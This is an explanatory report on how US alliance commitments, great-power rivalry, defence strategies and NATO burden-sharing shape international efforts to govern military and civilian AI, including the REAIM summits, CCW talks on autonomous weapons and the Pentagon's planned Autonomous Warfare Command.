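# How US security commitments and great-power rivalry shape multilateral AI governance

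## Security guarantees, great-power rivalry and the forums where AI rules are made

On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed 20 non-binding principles. The United States and China opted out. Several delegates said uncertainty about transatlantic ties had made some governments hesitant to sign, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

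That episode involves both multilateral AI governance and the system of American alliances. Multilateral AI governance is the effort by groups of states to agree on common rules for how governments and companies build and use AI. The United States has promised to help defend dozens of states, and it competes with China for the lead in AI. A government considering a limit on its own military AI has to ask who would defend it if a rival ignored the limit. Much of Europe and East Asia has relied on the United States for that defense since the 1950s.

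### Guarantees and the nuclear umbrella

A security guarantee is a promise by one state to help defend another, usually in a treaty. The best-known example is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each ally must assist, but only with "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. Separate US treaties cover Japan, South Korea and Australia. Taiwan has no such promise. Since 1979, American law has left open what the United States would do if China attacked, a stance diplomats call strategic ambiguity.

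Some security guarantees include extended nuclear deterrence, the use of one state's nuclear weapons to deter attacks on its allies. American policy has applied it to more than 30 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026). During the Cold War, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet forces attacked Western Europe. Even a limited strike could have grown into an all-out nuclear war between the superpowers, and American officials counted on that danger to deter Moscow.

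The US nuclear umbrella has also served as an instrument of arms control. While states negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, several American allies sought further assurances from Washington and pledged not to build nuclear weapons. Successive administrations wanted protection to go together with this restraint. The Congressional Research Service notes that an ally that comes to doubt the US promise may ask for more assurances, or may look for security elsewhere, even by acquiring its own nuclear weapons or the technical means to make them. An ally can also lose protection over its own weapons rules, as New Zealand did in the 1980s when the United States suspended its defence commitments after the country changed its policy on nuclear weapons.

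### Abandonment and entrapment

Most later work on alliance commitments starts from Glenn Snyder's (1984) *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. Allies fear both abandonment, which is being left undefended, and entrapment, which is being drawn into a partner's wars. (Snyder credited the pair of terms to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum.) Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that stands close to its ally is less likely to be abandoned, but it may embolden the ally and end up in a war it did not want. The protector also faces a trade-off. In Snyder's analysis, a vague commitment gives it more bargaining power over the ally, while an explicit one gives it more leverage over the adversary.

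These fears also limit what a state can offer its rivals. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before 1914, understood that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany. Snyder argued that Grey could do little to reassure Germany because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. A government today might likewise see the merit of an AI limit that would reassure a rival, but refuse it for fear of how its ally would react. Snyder thought the problem was milder with two superpowers than with several comparable powers. It is unclear which situation describes a world where the United States and China lead in AI but many other states have capable armed forces.

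RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which a US commitment emboldened an ally to behave aggressively and the United States then fought a war on its behalf. Less direct alliance pressures, such as US concern for its reputation among allies, did contribute to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. Weaker allies also fear entanglement, and Peh, Park and Paik (2026) point out that a weaker ally has little control over the stronger one but still faces the consequences of its actions.

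Military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use for any purpose from logistics to targeting, gives allies new reasons for both fears. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that faster combat leaves allies less time for the consultation that joint decisions require, and that adversaries could use AI to spread false information that makes allies doubt one another's commitments. Public opinion may also strain alliances. In a survey the article cites, 52 per cent of Americans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, compared with 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans. South Korea and Germany together hosted more than 60,000 American troops at the time, and either government might object if those forces wanted to use such weapons from its soil.

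### The security dilemma between rivals

Rivals that want only to be safe can still frighten each other into an arms race. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. In his example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

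Software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images is a modern equivalent. A state may want it for early warning, but it can also guide a strike on the launchers, and the rival that owns them cannot tell from outside which use the state intends. If the rival responds by building more launchers or automating its decision to fire, both states are worse off.

Jervis used two simple games to work out when states escape this trap. Suppose each of two states either keeps to a limit (C) or ignores it (D), and write a state's own choice first. Its order of preference is then:

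- in the Stag Hunt, CC > DC > DD > CD;
- in the Prisoner's Dilemma, DC > CC > DD > CD.

In both games, a state does worst when it keeps the limit while the other side ignores it (CD). In the Stag Hunt, a state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and will keep the limit if it trusts the other side to do the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, a state does better by ignoring the limit whatever the other side does, so trust does not help. Indefinite repetition changes this, because a state that cheats now may lose the other side's cooperation later. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible restrictions and the wish not to limit themselves compared with their adversaries.

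Jervis argues that the main driver of the security dilemma is the fear of cooperating while the other side defects (CD), so states that can survive being cheated find it easier to cooperate. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, whereas Austria, with strong powers on its borders, could not. A security guarantee might give an ally some of the protection that the Channel gave Britain. An ally backed by American forces loses less if it observes a limit on autonomous weapons and a rival cheats, but if it doubts that those forces would come, it has more reason to keep every weapon it can get. The rival, however, sees the same guarantee as adding to the forces it faces, so American protection that makes restraint less risky for Japan may make restraint look more dangerous to China.

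*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* adds two conditions that ease the problem: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive forces look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. Inspectors can count ships, but they can't see what a program that recognises vehicles is for, and its owner can change its purpose with an update.

### Where states make the rules

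No single body has authority over AI. States work through overlapping forums that differ in membership, subject and, above all, how they reach decisions.

| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 128 states, among them the US, Russia and China | Consensus | Protocols bind states that accept them |
| UN General Assembly, First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | No; resolutions recommend |
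| REAIM summits on military AI | States that choose to attend | Each state endorses or declines | No |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI | States that endorse it | Each state endorses or declines | No |
| Civilian AI summits | Governments and international organisations, with companies attending | Each government endorses or declines | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Experts write reports | No |
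| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Discussion, then a summary by the co-chairs | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | European states, and others that join | Negotiated treaty; each state decides whether to ratify | Yes, for states that ratify |

The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but not the rest of military AI. REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, covers the whole field. The Netherlands and South Korea founded it, and its summits in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña included industry, academics and civil society as well as governments, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. States can still endorse a summit's text after the meeting ends, and the Spanish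 Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 states. China and the United States both endorsed the first summit's text, but of the two only the United States endorsed the second's, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. Washington launched its Political Declaration at the first summit as a separate text that other governments could join.

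The General Assembly's First Committee handles disarmament, and its Second Committee handles economic questions. Each votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. The REAIM summits are connected to the Assembly through the Netherlands and South Korea, which also sponsored its resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. RSIS interprets this sponsorship as an attempt to bring the summits' ideas to a wider audience.

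On the civilian side, a series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced voluntary principles that more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel to assess research on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue to give every member a place to discuss policy. Neither can make rules. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention for signature in 2024. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI.

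### Who can block an agreement

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a decision passes only if no party objects. Panama therefore has the same formal power to block a decision as Russia. But a state that objects alone comes under pressure from the others, and a great power can withstand that pressure for years, longer than a small state can.

The rule also weakens texts before any state has to refuse them. In October 2026, a month before the conference that would set the CCW's programme, seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, scaled this back to 15 days in each of two years, with the draft protocol due in 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on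 autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. On 21 November the conference settled for less than Schialer had proposed, giving a group of governmental experts two years to draft an "instrument" and putting off the question of whether it will be binding. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that had supported a binding instrument or been open to negotiating one.

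No state has a veto in the General Assembly. On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the CCW conference closed, 163 countries voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons. RSIS notes that the Assembly's 2025 resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons passed even though every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

A UN General Assembly resolution is only a recommendation, but a majority can use one to open treaty talks or adopt a treaty text. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, the Assembly adopted the same text by vote. Russia abstained and has never joined. Voting lets the majority adopt a treaty, but the states whose weapons matter most may not join it. Requiring consensus keeps those states in the negotiations but lets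 them limit what is agreed. The AI summits avoid the veto by letting each government choose whether to sign, but signing creates no legal duty.

### Why military and civilian AI have separate rules

AI is hard to separate into civilian and military technology. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an enabler rather than a weapon, and most of its military uses are routine, such as sorting satellite images or drone video. Civilian companies have much of the expertise. Google worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, until employee protests led it to withdraw.

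Civilian and military AI fall under separate rules partly because of who has the power to make them. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, observes that the EU's AI Act exempts defence and national security, and that broader AI frameworks have largely avoided military uses. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's founding statute has excluded national defence from its remit since 1949, and its AI convention excludes it too. The UN General Assembly likewise limited its scientific panel and Global Dialogue to non-military AI. The separation also has a political reason, since governments that guard their freedom of action in defence join civilian agreements more readily when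 those agreements don't restrict it.

The same image-recognition model can fall under the EU AI Act when a company sells it to an employer and outside the Act when a defence ministry uses it only to find targets. An American security guarantee directly affects what an ally's army may need, but it affects the ally's rules for companies less directly. Trade and technology may influence those rules as much as troops do.

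There are five competing views on how AI governance should respond to US security commitments and great-power rivalry. One is that American protection makes AI agreements possible, another is that American advantage in AI must come first, and a third is that no agreement will last until Washington and Beijing agree. Some governments and scholars want other states to write rules without waiting for either, while others want the United Nations to write them. There is evidence on three of the disputed points: whether allies follow Washington in votes on AI resolutions, whether doubt about American protection makes states less willing to limit military AI, and whether dependence on the United States shapes allies' rules for civilian AI.

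## How American commitments, military spending and priorities have changed

Two American administrations have set out their military priorities since 2022. Each published a National Security Strategy, which covers the president's foreign policy as a whole, and a National Defense Strategy, in which the Pentagon explains what the armed forces will do about it. The Biden administration issued the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022) and the Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022) in October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The second Trump administration released the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) in December 2025 and the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) the following month. (The administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War, but its legal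 name is still the Department of Defense.)

These documents are statements of intent. Presidential orders, laws passed by Congress and the location of American forces give an ally better evidence of whether the United States would defend it.

### The strategies of 2022 and 2025–26

| Subject | Biden administration, 2022 | Trump administration, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | "our most important strategic asset" | must "assume primary responsibility for their regions" |
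| Europe | "our foundational partner" | faces "civilizational erasure", yet remains "strategically and culturally vital" |
| Western Hemisphere | should be "stable, peaceful, and democratic" | the US will "restore American military dominance" |
| China | the Pentagon's "pacing challenge" | deter it "through strength, not confrontation" |

In 2022 the Biden administration called itself "unequivocally committed" to collective defence under Article 5 and renewed the promise of extended nuclear deterrence. The Trump administration's two documents mention neither Article 5 nor extended deterrence by name, but omitting the terms falls well short of renouncing the commitments. The 2025 strategy still lists American allies among those the nuclear arsenal should protect, and the Pentagon asks Europeans to take over only their conventional defence. At the June 2025 NATO summit in The Hague, the United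 States joined the other members in reaffirming Article 5, and allies accepted a higher spending target.

The Pentagon's case for handing Europe's conventional defence to Europeans is mostly economic. The Pentagon calls Russia a "persistent but manageable threat" and notes that the other NATO members have a combined GDP of $26 trillion, against Russia's $2 trillion. GDP measures what Europe could afford rather than what its armies have now, so the speed of the handover matters a good deal to the states nearest Russia. OSW's *US National Defense Strategy* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, describes the plan as a rapid transfer of responsibility that applies particularly to Europe.

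The Biden administration also counted on European allies to spend more, and it wanted South Korea to lead the two countries' combined defence with American forces in support. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that every president since NATO's founding has asked Europeans to do more. The changes it identifies are the harsher language, the central place of spending in alliance relations, and the idea that American forces will shrink as European ones grow.

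The newer documents also set out rewards for cooperative countries. The Pentagon will favour "model allies" in arms sales and intelligence sharing. These are allies that spend enough and visibly act against threats in their own regions. The White House also offers better commercial terms and access to technology to countries that take on more of their own security and align their export controls with America's. Neither document explains what happens to an ally that falls short. EPRS (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, cites an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, who warns that the strategy relies heavily on allies without specifying the consequences if they invest too little.

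AI is a small part of these changes. In 2022 the Pentagon planned to be a "fast-follower" in AI, adopting what the commercial market developed. The 2026 defence strategy mentions AI only as a tool for expanding arms production. The White House was more ambitious in 2025, listing as a core national interest that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, should "drive the world forward". The Biden administration had wanted to shape the rules for new technology with its partners, whereas the Trump administration promised to resist the "sovereignty-sapping incursions" of transnational organisations.

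### The defence budget and the money for AI

Several different totals go by the name of the US defence budget. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, three matter:

- The annual defence authorisation act set a level of about $901 billion. It covers the Pentagon and the Energy Department's work on nuclear weapons, but it permits spending without providing the money.
- The defence appropriations act, which does provide money, came to about $839 billion. It leaves out military construction and most of the nuclear weapons work.
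- The tax-and-spending law of July 2025 added about $150 billion for defence, available over several years, outside the normal annual process.

The ordinary military budget has grown less than the administration's language might suggest. Congress authorised $858 billion for fiscal 2023 and about 5 per cent more for fiscal 2026, an increase smaller than inflation over those three years. The growth in total military spending came from the July 2025 law. In January 2026, Trump called for a $1.5 trillion military budget for fiscal 2027, about two-thirds more than Congress had authorised for fiscal 2026.

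Figures for AI are harder to compare because administrations count different things. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, the first time it had given them their own category. That sum covers air, sea and land drones and the software that lets them work together, which means much of it pays for airframes and hulls. The Biden administration's fiscal 2025 request included about $1.8 billion for AI under a narrower definition, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth in AI spending. The $13.4 billion is also what the Pentagon requested, not what it received, since Congress funds the programmes through many separate accounts.

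### The Pentagon's AI strategy and the planned drone command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a January 2026 memorandum. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to give staff new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered officials to include terms in AI contracts that let the military use the product for any lawful purpose. If the Pentagon accepts no limits from its suppliers beyond existing law, a new treaty would restrict its use of AI in ways that its contracts do not.

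The memorandum started seven projects with deadlines. One tests ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled forces, and another builds AI agents to help plan and manage battles. A department can carry out orders like these without new legislation.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is at an earlier stage. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), one of the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. It would advance the use of robotic and autonomous systems across all the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Hegseth said in October that each service would also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service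 secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The planning team for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to consult Congress by the end of December about special powers to buy equipment, and to send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but if Congress is reluctant, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. This might let Hegseth assemble much of the organisation before lawmakers approve it.

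The name may suggest more machine decision-making than the plan contains. The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", that is, making an enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. Human pilots can fly such drones remotely, but it is hard to provide pilots for thousands of drones at once, and an enemy can jam the radio links. A command that fielded drones on that scale would have a strong incentive to automate more of their work, and therefore a strong reason to object to a treaty that forbade it.

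### Where American forces went

US deployments in the Western Hemisphere matched the stated strategy. The 2025 document announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century US policy of keeping outside powers from interfering in the Americas. By then the Navy had around a dozen warships in the Caribbean, including an aircraft carrier, compared with the usual one or two. CSIS estimated that these ships made up 38 per cent of the Navy's strength then at sea. It also counted 11,000 troops in the region in December 2025, around eight times the normal level. In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Three weeks later, the Pentagon's strategy presented the operation as an example to others.

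Changes in Europe have been smaller. The United States raised its presence there to about 100,000 troops after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In October 2025 the Pentagon announced that one brigade, part of which had been stationed in Romania, would return home and not be replaced. Congress then restricted larger cuts. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 bars the Pentagon from keeping its forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days unless it first certifies that the reduction serves American interests and that it has consulted NATO allies. A determined administration could meet those conditions, but it would have to make the cuts openly.

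The same act discourages cutting US forces in South Korea below 28,500 troops. Both governments usually cite that number, although CSIS puts the actual force at 24,000. In its strategy, the Pentagon expects South Korea to take "primary responsibility" for deterring the North and links this to "updating" the American presence. Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026) noted that this wording followed multiple reports of planned withdrawals. CSIS infers that the United States might move away from ground troops and fighter aircraft toward missile defence, but the strategy contains no numbers or dates.

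A war elsewhere tends to draw American missile defences away from allies in Asia. In 2025 the United States moved Patriot air-defence batteries from South Korea to the Middle East for several months. That December the White House wrote that the days when the Middle East dominated American foreign policy were "thankfully over", but on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Such a war affects allies in Asia because the interceptors that stop Iranian missiles are the same types that would defend South Korea and Japan.

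The Pentagon had foreseen this difficulty in its strategy, which describes a "simultaneity problem", the danger that several opponents act at once in different regions, and proposes that allies outside the Indo-Pacific provide most of the defence in their own regions. The Stimson Center doubts that the administration has accepted what this requires, and judges that the ranking of priorities will remain "more aspirational than reality" until Washington takes real risks in less important regions. The war with Iran supports that criticism because it soon required more American attention in a region that was supposed to need less.

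The dispute over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, raised a different kind of doubt because Denmark faced pressure over its own territory from the state that had promised to defend it. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries for opposing an American takeover of the island. On 21 January he dropped the tariff threat, ruled out force and spoke of a framework for a future deal. Two days later, in its new strategy, the Pentagon promised options to "guarantee" American military and commercial access to Greenland. No American forces moved against the island. Snyder's concepts of abandonment and entrapment do not quite describe the danger Denmark faced.

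In the Pacific, the United States has kept its commitment to AUKUS, a 2021 pact under which it and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The Pentagon began reviewing the pact in June 2025 and finished that December without cancelling it. The Biden administration had presented AUKUS as a model of cooperation, but it does not appear in either of the Trump administration's strategies. Its absence from those documents did not mean that the United States was withdrawing.

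### Two tracks toward China

The administration has sought calmer relations with China while preparing to deny it a military victory. The Pentagon says it does not want to "strangle or humiliate" China and seeks a "decent peace" that Beijing could also accept. It promises a wider range of contacts with the Chinese armed forces to avoid clashes and contain any that occur. Outside the Beltway's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy* notes that the Pentagon's strategy appeared while Trump was preparing for a summit with Xi Jinping and the White House was trying to lower tensions over Taiwan. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy, issued during Trump's first term, described China far more harshly.

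The 2026 document does not mention Taiwan, whereas in 2022 the Department of Defense warned that Chinese pressure on the island was destabilising. But weeks before the 2026 document appeared, the White House had called deterring a conflict over Taiwan "a priority". The Pentagon also plans a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off the Asian mainland that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. Such a defence aims to convince an attacker that an attack would fail. CSIS therefore counts support for Taiwan among the continuities, though it found the omission surprising.

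Competition over technology continues alongside the diplomacy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In its 2025 strategy, the White House calls for research to preserve the American advantage in AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems, which it expects to decide the future of military power. The military contacts the Pentagon proposes can lower the risk of an accidental war without reducing either side's capability. A limit on military AI would be harder to fit into this policy because it could require the United States to give up part of the advantage that the export controls and research are meant to protect.

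### How much has changed

The turn to the Western Hemisphere is the clearest large change, because it is evident in the documents, the orders and the ship deployments. CSIS considers it probably the greatest change in the defence strategy. The new terms offered to Europe are also a large policy change, although the troop movements of 2025 were modest. European governments plan their forces years ahead, so a stated US intention to do less affects what they buy long before any brigade leaves.

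Much of the language about defending the homeland has had limited effect on the armed forces. Homeland defence is the Pentagon's first priority, and Trump has sent troops to the southern border and to American cities, but CSIS calculates that these missions have used less than 1 per cent of military personnel. The softer wording on China is also mainly rhetorical, at least in military planning. The Biden administration also wanted open lines of communication with the Chinese military, and the Trump administration still intends to build a force that could defeat an attack along the island chain.

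It is too early to judge the Autonomous Warfare Command, which in early December 2026 had a mission and a timetable but no permanent commander or authorisation from Congress. The lasting effect of the Greenland dispute is also uncertain, because although Trump withdrew the tariff threat within days, allies may take much longer to decide whether a president could make such a threat again.

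## Who pays for American protection and who gains from it

In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its national income on defence, while Denmark spent 3.3 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argued that allies that each pursued their own interests would share the costs in much the same way, so there was no need to explain the gap by American moral superiority or European irresponsibility, as some observers did.

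### Why small allies underpay

Economists call deterrence a public good. If an alliance deters an attack, every member is safer, including those that paid nothing, and covering one more member adds little to the cost. Each state considers only its own benefit when deciding what to spend, so the ally that values defence most, usually the one with the largest economy, keeps spending after the others have stopped.

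Suppose a large and a small ally each value their combined defence spending G at v·ln(G), where ln is the natural logarithm and v is how much that state cares about defence. Each pays 1 per unit. A little more defence is worth v/G per unit to a state, so it buys until G reaches its own v, and buys nothing if its ally's spending already exceeds that amount.

- Let v be 4 for the large ally and 1 for the small one. The large ally buys 4. More defence would then be worth only 1/4 per unit to the small ally, so it buys 0.
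- Now let the large ally's v fall to 2, perhaps because another region worries it more. The total falls to 2. More defence is worth 1/2 per unit to the small ally, still less than it costs, so the small ally still buys 0.

The small ally has lost half its protection and has not replaced any of it. It would start paying only if the large ally's v dropped below 1. Both totals are also too low for the alliance as a whole. If the two allies added their benefits together, they would buy 5 at the outset and 3 after the change.

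Allies may therefore not spend more when their protector loses interest, but a greater threat to them can make them do so. If the small ally's v rose from 1 to 3 while the large ally's stayed at 2, the small ally would buy 3 and the large ally would buy nothing.

The simple formula produces these all-or-nothing results. In practice, free protection leaves a state with more money, and it may spend some of that on its own forces. Olson and Zeckhauser found that this makes the split less extreme, though the large ally still pays more than its share. They also expected the pattern to disappear during all-out war or "exceptional insecurity", when a state may keep up its own effort however much its allies add. Britain did so between 1941 and 1944 as the United States mobilised.

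Their 1964 figures fit the theory moderately well. Across 14 allies, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was about 0.5. The largest exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, largely because it was fighting to keep its African colonies, which served Portugal more than NATO. Later economists explained such cases with a joint product model, in which one budget buys both shared deterrence and private benefits. The more of the benefit a state keeps for itself, the less it can gain by leaving the spending to others. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) reviews both approaches.

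### The 5 per cent pledge

At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members pledged to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. Their previous goal, set in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea, was 2 per cent. The new pledge has two parts, as NATO (2026) explains:

- at least 3.5 per cent for core defence, which includes troops, weapons, operations and military pensions;
- up to 1.5 per cent for related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and expanding the arms industry.

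Each ally submits annual plans, and the allies will review the arrangement in 2029, after the next American presidential election.

Spain accepted the pledge only after an exchange of letters. Rutte (2025), NATO's secretary general, wrote on 22 June that the agreement would give Spain "flexibility to determine its own sovereign path". The Government of Spain (2025) replied the same day that it was committing to its capability targets (the forces and equipment NATO asks of each ally) "regardless of the share of GDP" they required.

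NATO's July 2026 estimates, which cover only core defence, put Lithuania's spending at 5.33 per cent of GDP, Estonia's at 5.11, Latvia's at 4.92 and Poland's at 4.68, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) by the Estonian research institute ICDS. Greece, at 3.65 per cent, is the only other ally above 3.5. The United States spends about 3.2 per cent, down from 3.71 in 2014, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026). Ten allies are slightly above 2 per cent, and Slovenia is below it at 1.61.

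European allies and Canada will spend about $634 billion on defence in 2026, compared with $850 billion for the United States, both in 2021 prices. Their share of NATO's total has risen from 30.3 per cent in 2021 to 42.7 per cent. These figures include all American military spending, even on forces meant for Asia or the Caribbean, so they overstate what the United States pays to defend Europe.

In 1964 the largest ally spent the highest share of its income on defense, but in 2026 three of the smallest, the Baltic states, spend the highest shares. The basic theory would not predict that, but its exception for unusually insecure countries fits them well.

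### Russian threat or American pressure

CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that European allies and Canada raised their defence spending by 33 per cent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Average annual growth rose from under 4 per cent to more than 15 per cent. The slower period included Trump's first term, when he complained loudly about allied budgets. Growth accelerated with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Biden was in office for most of the faster period. NATO puts the 2025 increase at nearly 20 per cent, which means spending grew by about 13 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, before Trump returned.

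The geography of the spending increases also suggests that Russia drove them. Washington pressed all its allies to spend more, but the states with the most to fear from a Russian attack have gone furthest. US military spending grew too, by nearly $59 billion in real terms between 2022 and 2025, more than any other ally's, so Europeans were not simply making up for American cuts. A state content to rely on its allies would have responded to that growth by spending less.

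American pressure explains the size of the new target better than the Russian threat does. Trump had demanded 5 per cent before the Hague summit, when most allies planned far less. Pressure may also explain why 12 allies finished 2025 only just above the old 2 per cent goal, since governments that based their budgets on the threat alone would be unlikely to converge on the same round number. The two causes can also reinforce each other. A Lithuanian government that doubts the US would help has more to fear from Russia, even if the Russian army has not changed.

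A protector can pressure an ally more effectively if it can withdraw protection from that ally specifically. In the worked example, the small ally would pay up to about 2.4 to avoid having to defend itself alone. But the large ally buys 4 units of defense for its own sake, so its threat to withdraw protection is credible only if it can exclude the small ally while still defending others.

The Trump administration has looked for ways to use American protection as leverage over allies. In June 2026 Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe, and said that US "annual NATO dues" would depend on other countries meeting their targets. The dues give Washington little leverage, because the American share of NATO's common funds is, according to CSIS, about 14.9 per cent of $5.2 billion, or less than $800 million a year. Bases matter far more to the countries that host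 them. Rachel Ellehuus, a former senior American adviser at NATO quoted by Cook in *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies*, objected that using deployments as a reward or punishment shows adversaries that US commitments "have a price tag".

### How governments see the bargain

The American case is about scarcity as well as fairness. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told NATO defence ministers in February 2026 that an indefinite American guarantee of Europe's security was "an aspiration divorced from resources", as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. This argument is strong because a ship or an interceptor cannot be in the Baltic and the Pacific at the same time. In remarks published by the US Department of War, Colby also called the handover of conventional defence to Europeans a return to NATO's founding purpose.

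Poland and the Baltic states largely accept that argument and spend a higher share of their income on defence than Americans do. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, puts his country's total at almost 7 per cent of GDP once related spending is included. These states would be the battlefield in a Russian attack, and deterring a war costs them much less than fighting one. High spending also gives Washington fewer reasons to leave. The American troops on their soil provide more than fighting strength, because a Russian attack that killed them would make it hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

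Germany increased its spending by more than $40 billion in real terms between 2022 and 2025, the most of any European ally, and in 2025 it changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its debt limit. Its governments have mainly wanted a stronger Europe inside NATO. France, which has its own nuclear weapons, has long argued that Europe must be able to act without American permission. The dispute over Greenland strengthened the French case, since a country that buys American aircraft also depends on the United States for spare parts and software. But independence is expensive, and ICDS lists tight budgets in France and the cancellation of the Future Combat Air System, a French, German and Spanish fighter project, among Europe's difficulties. Fageda (2026) reported in *España no está ahora sola frente a Trump* that Britain and Italy have also admitted that they will struggle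 to reach 5 per cent.

Spain's government disputes how allies' contributions are measured. At a press conference after NATO's July summit in Ankara, Pedro Sánchez cited a NATO committee's finding that Spain had met its capability targets for 2026, and said the country ranked seventh of 32 allies (*Press conference by the President of the Government of Spain, Pedro Sánchez*, 2026). Spain had about 3,000 personnel on NATO missions, the third-largest contingent, and was spending 44 per cent of its defence budget on new equipment.

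A year earlier the prime minister had put the extra cost of reaching 5 per cent at €350 billion by 2035. He said this would require about €3,000 more in tax per worker each year, or measures such as cutting pensions by 40 per cent (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez's speech following the agreement reached between Spain and NATO*, 2025). Sánchez chose examples likely to alarm voters, but the objection to judging armies by their budgets is sound, because NATO's total includes military pensions and unsuccessful research projects, neither of which stops an attack.

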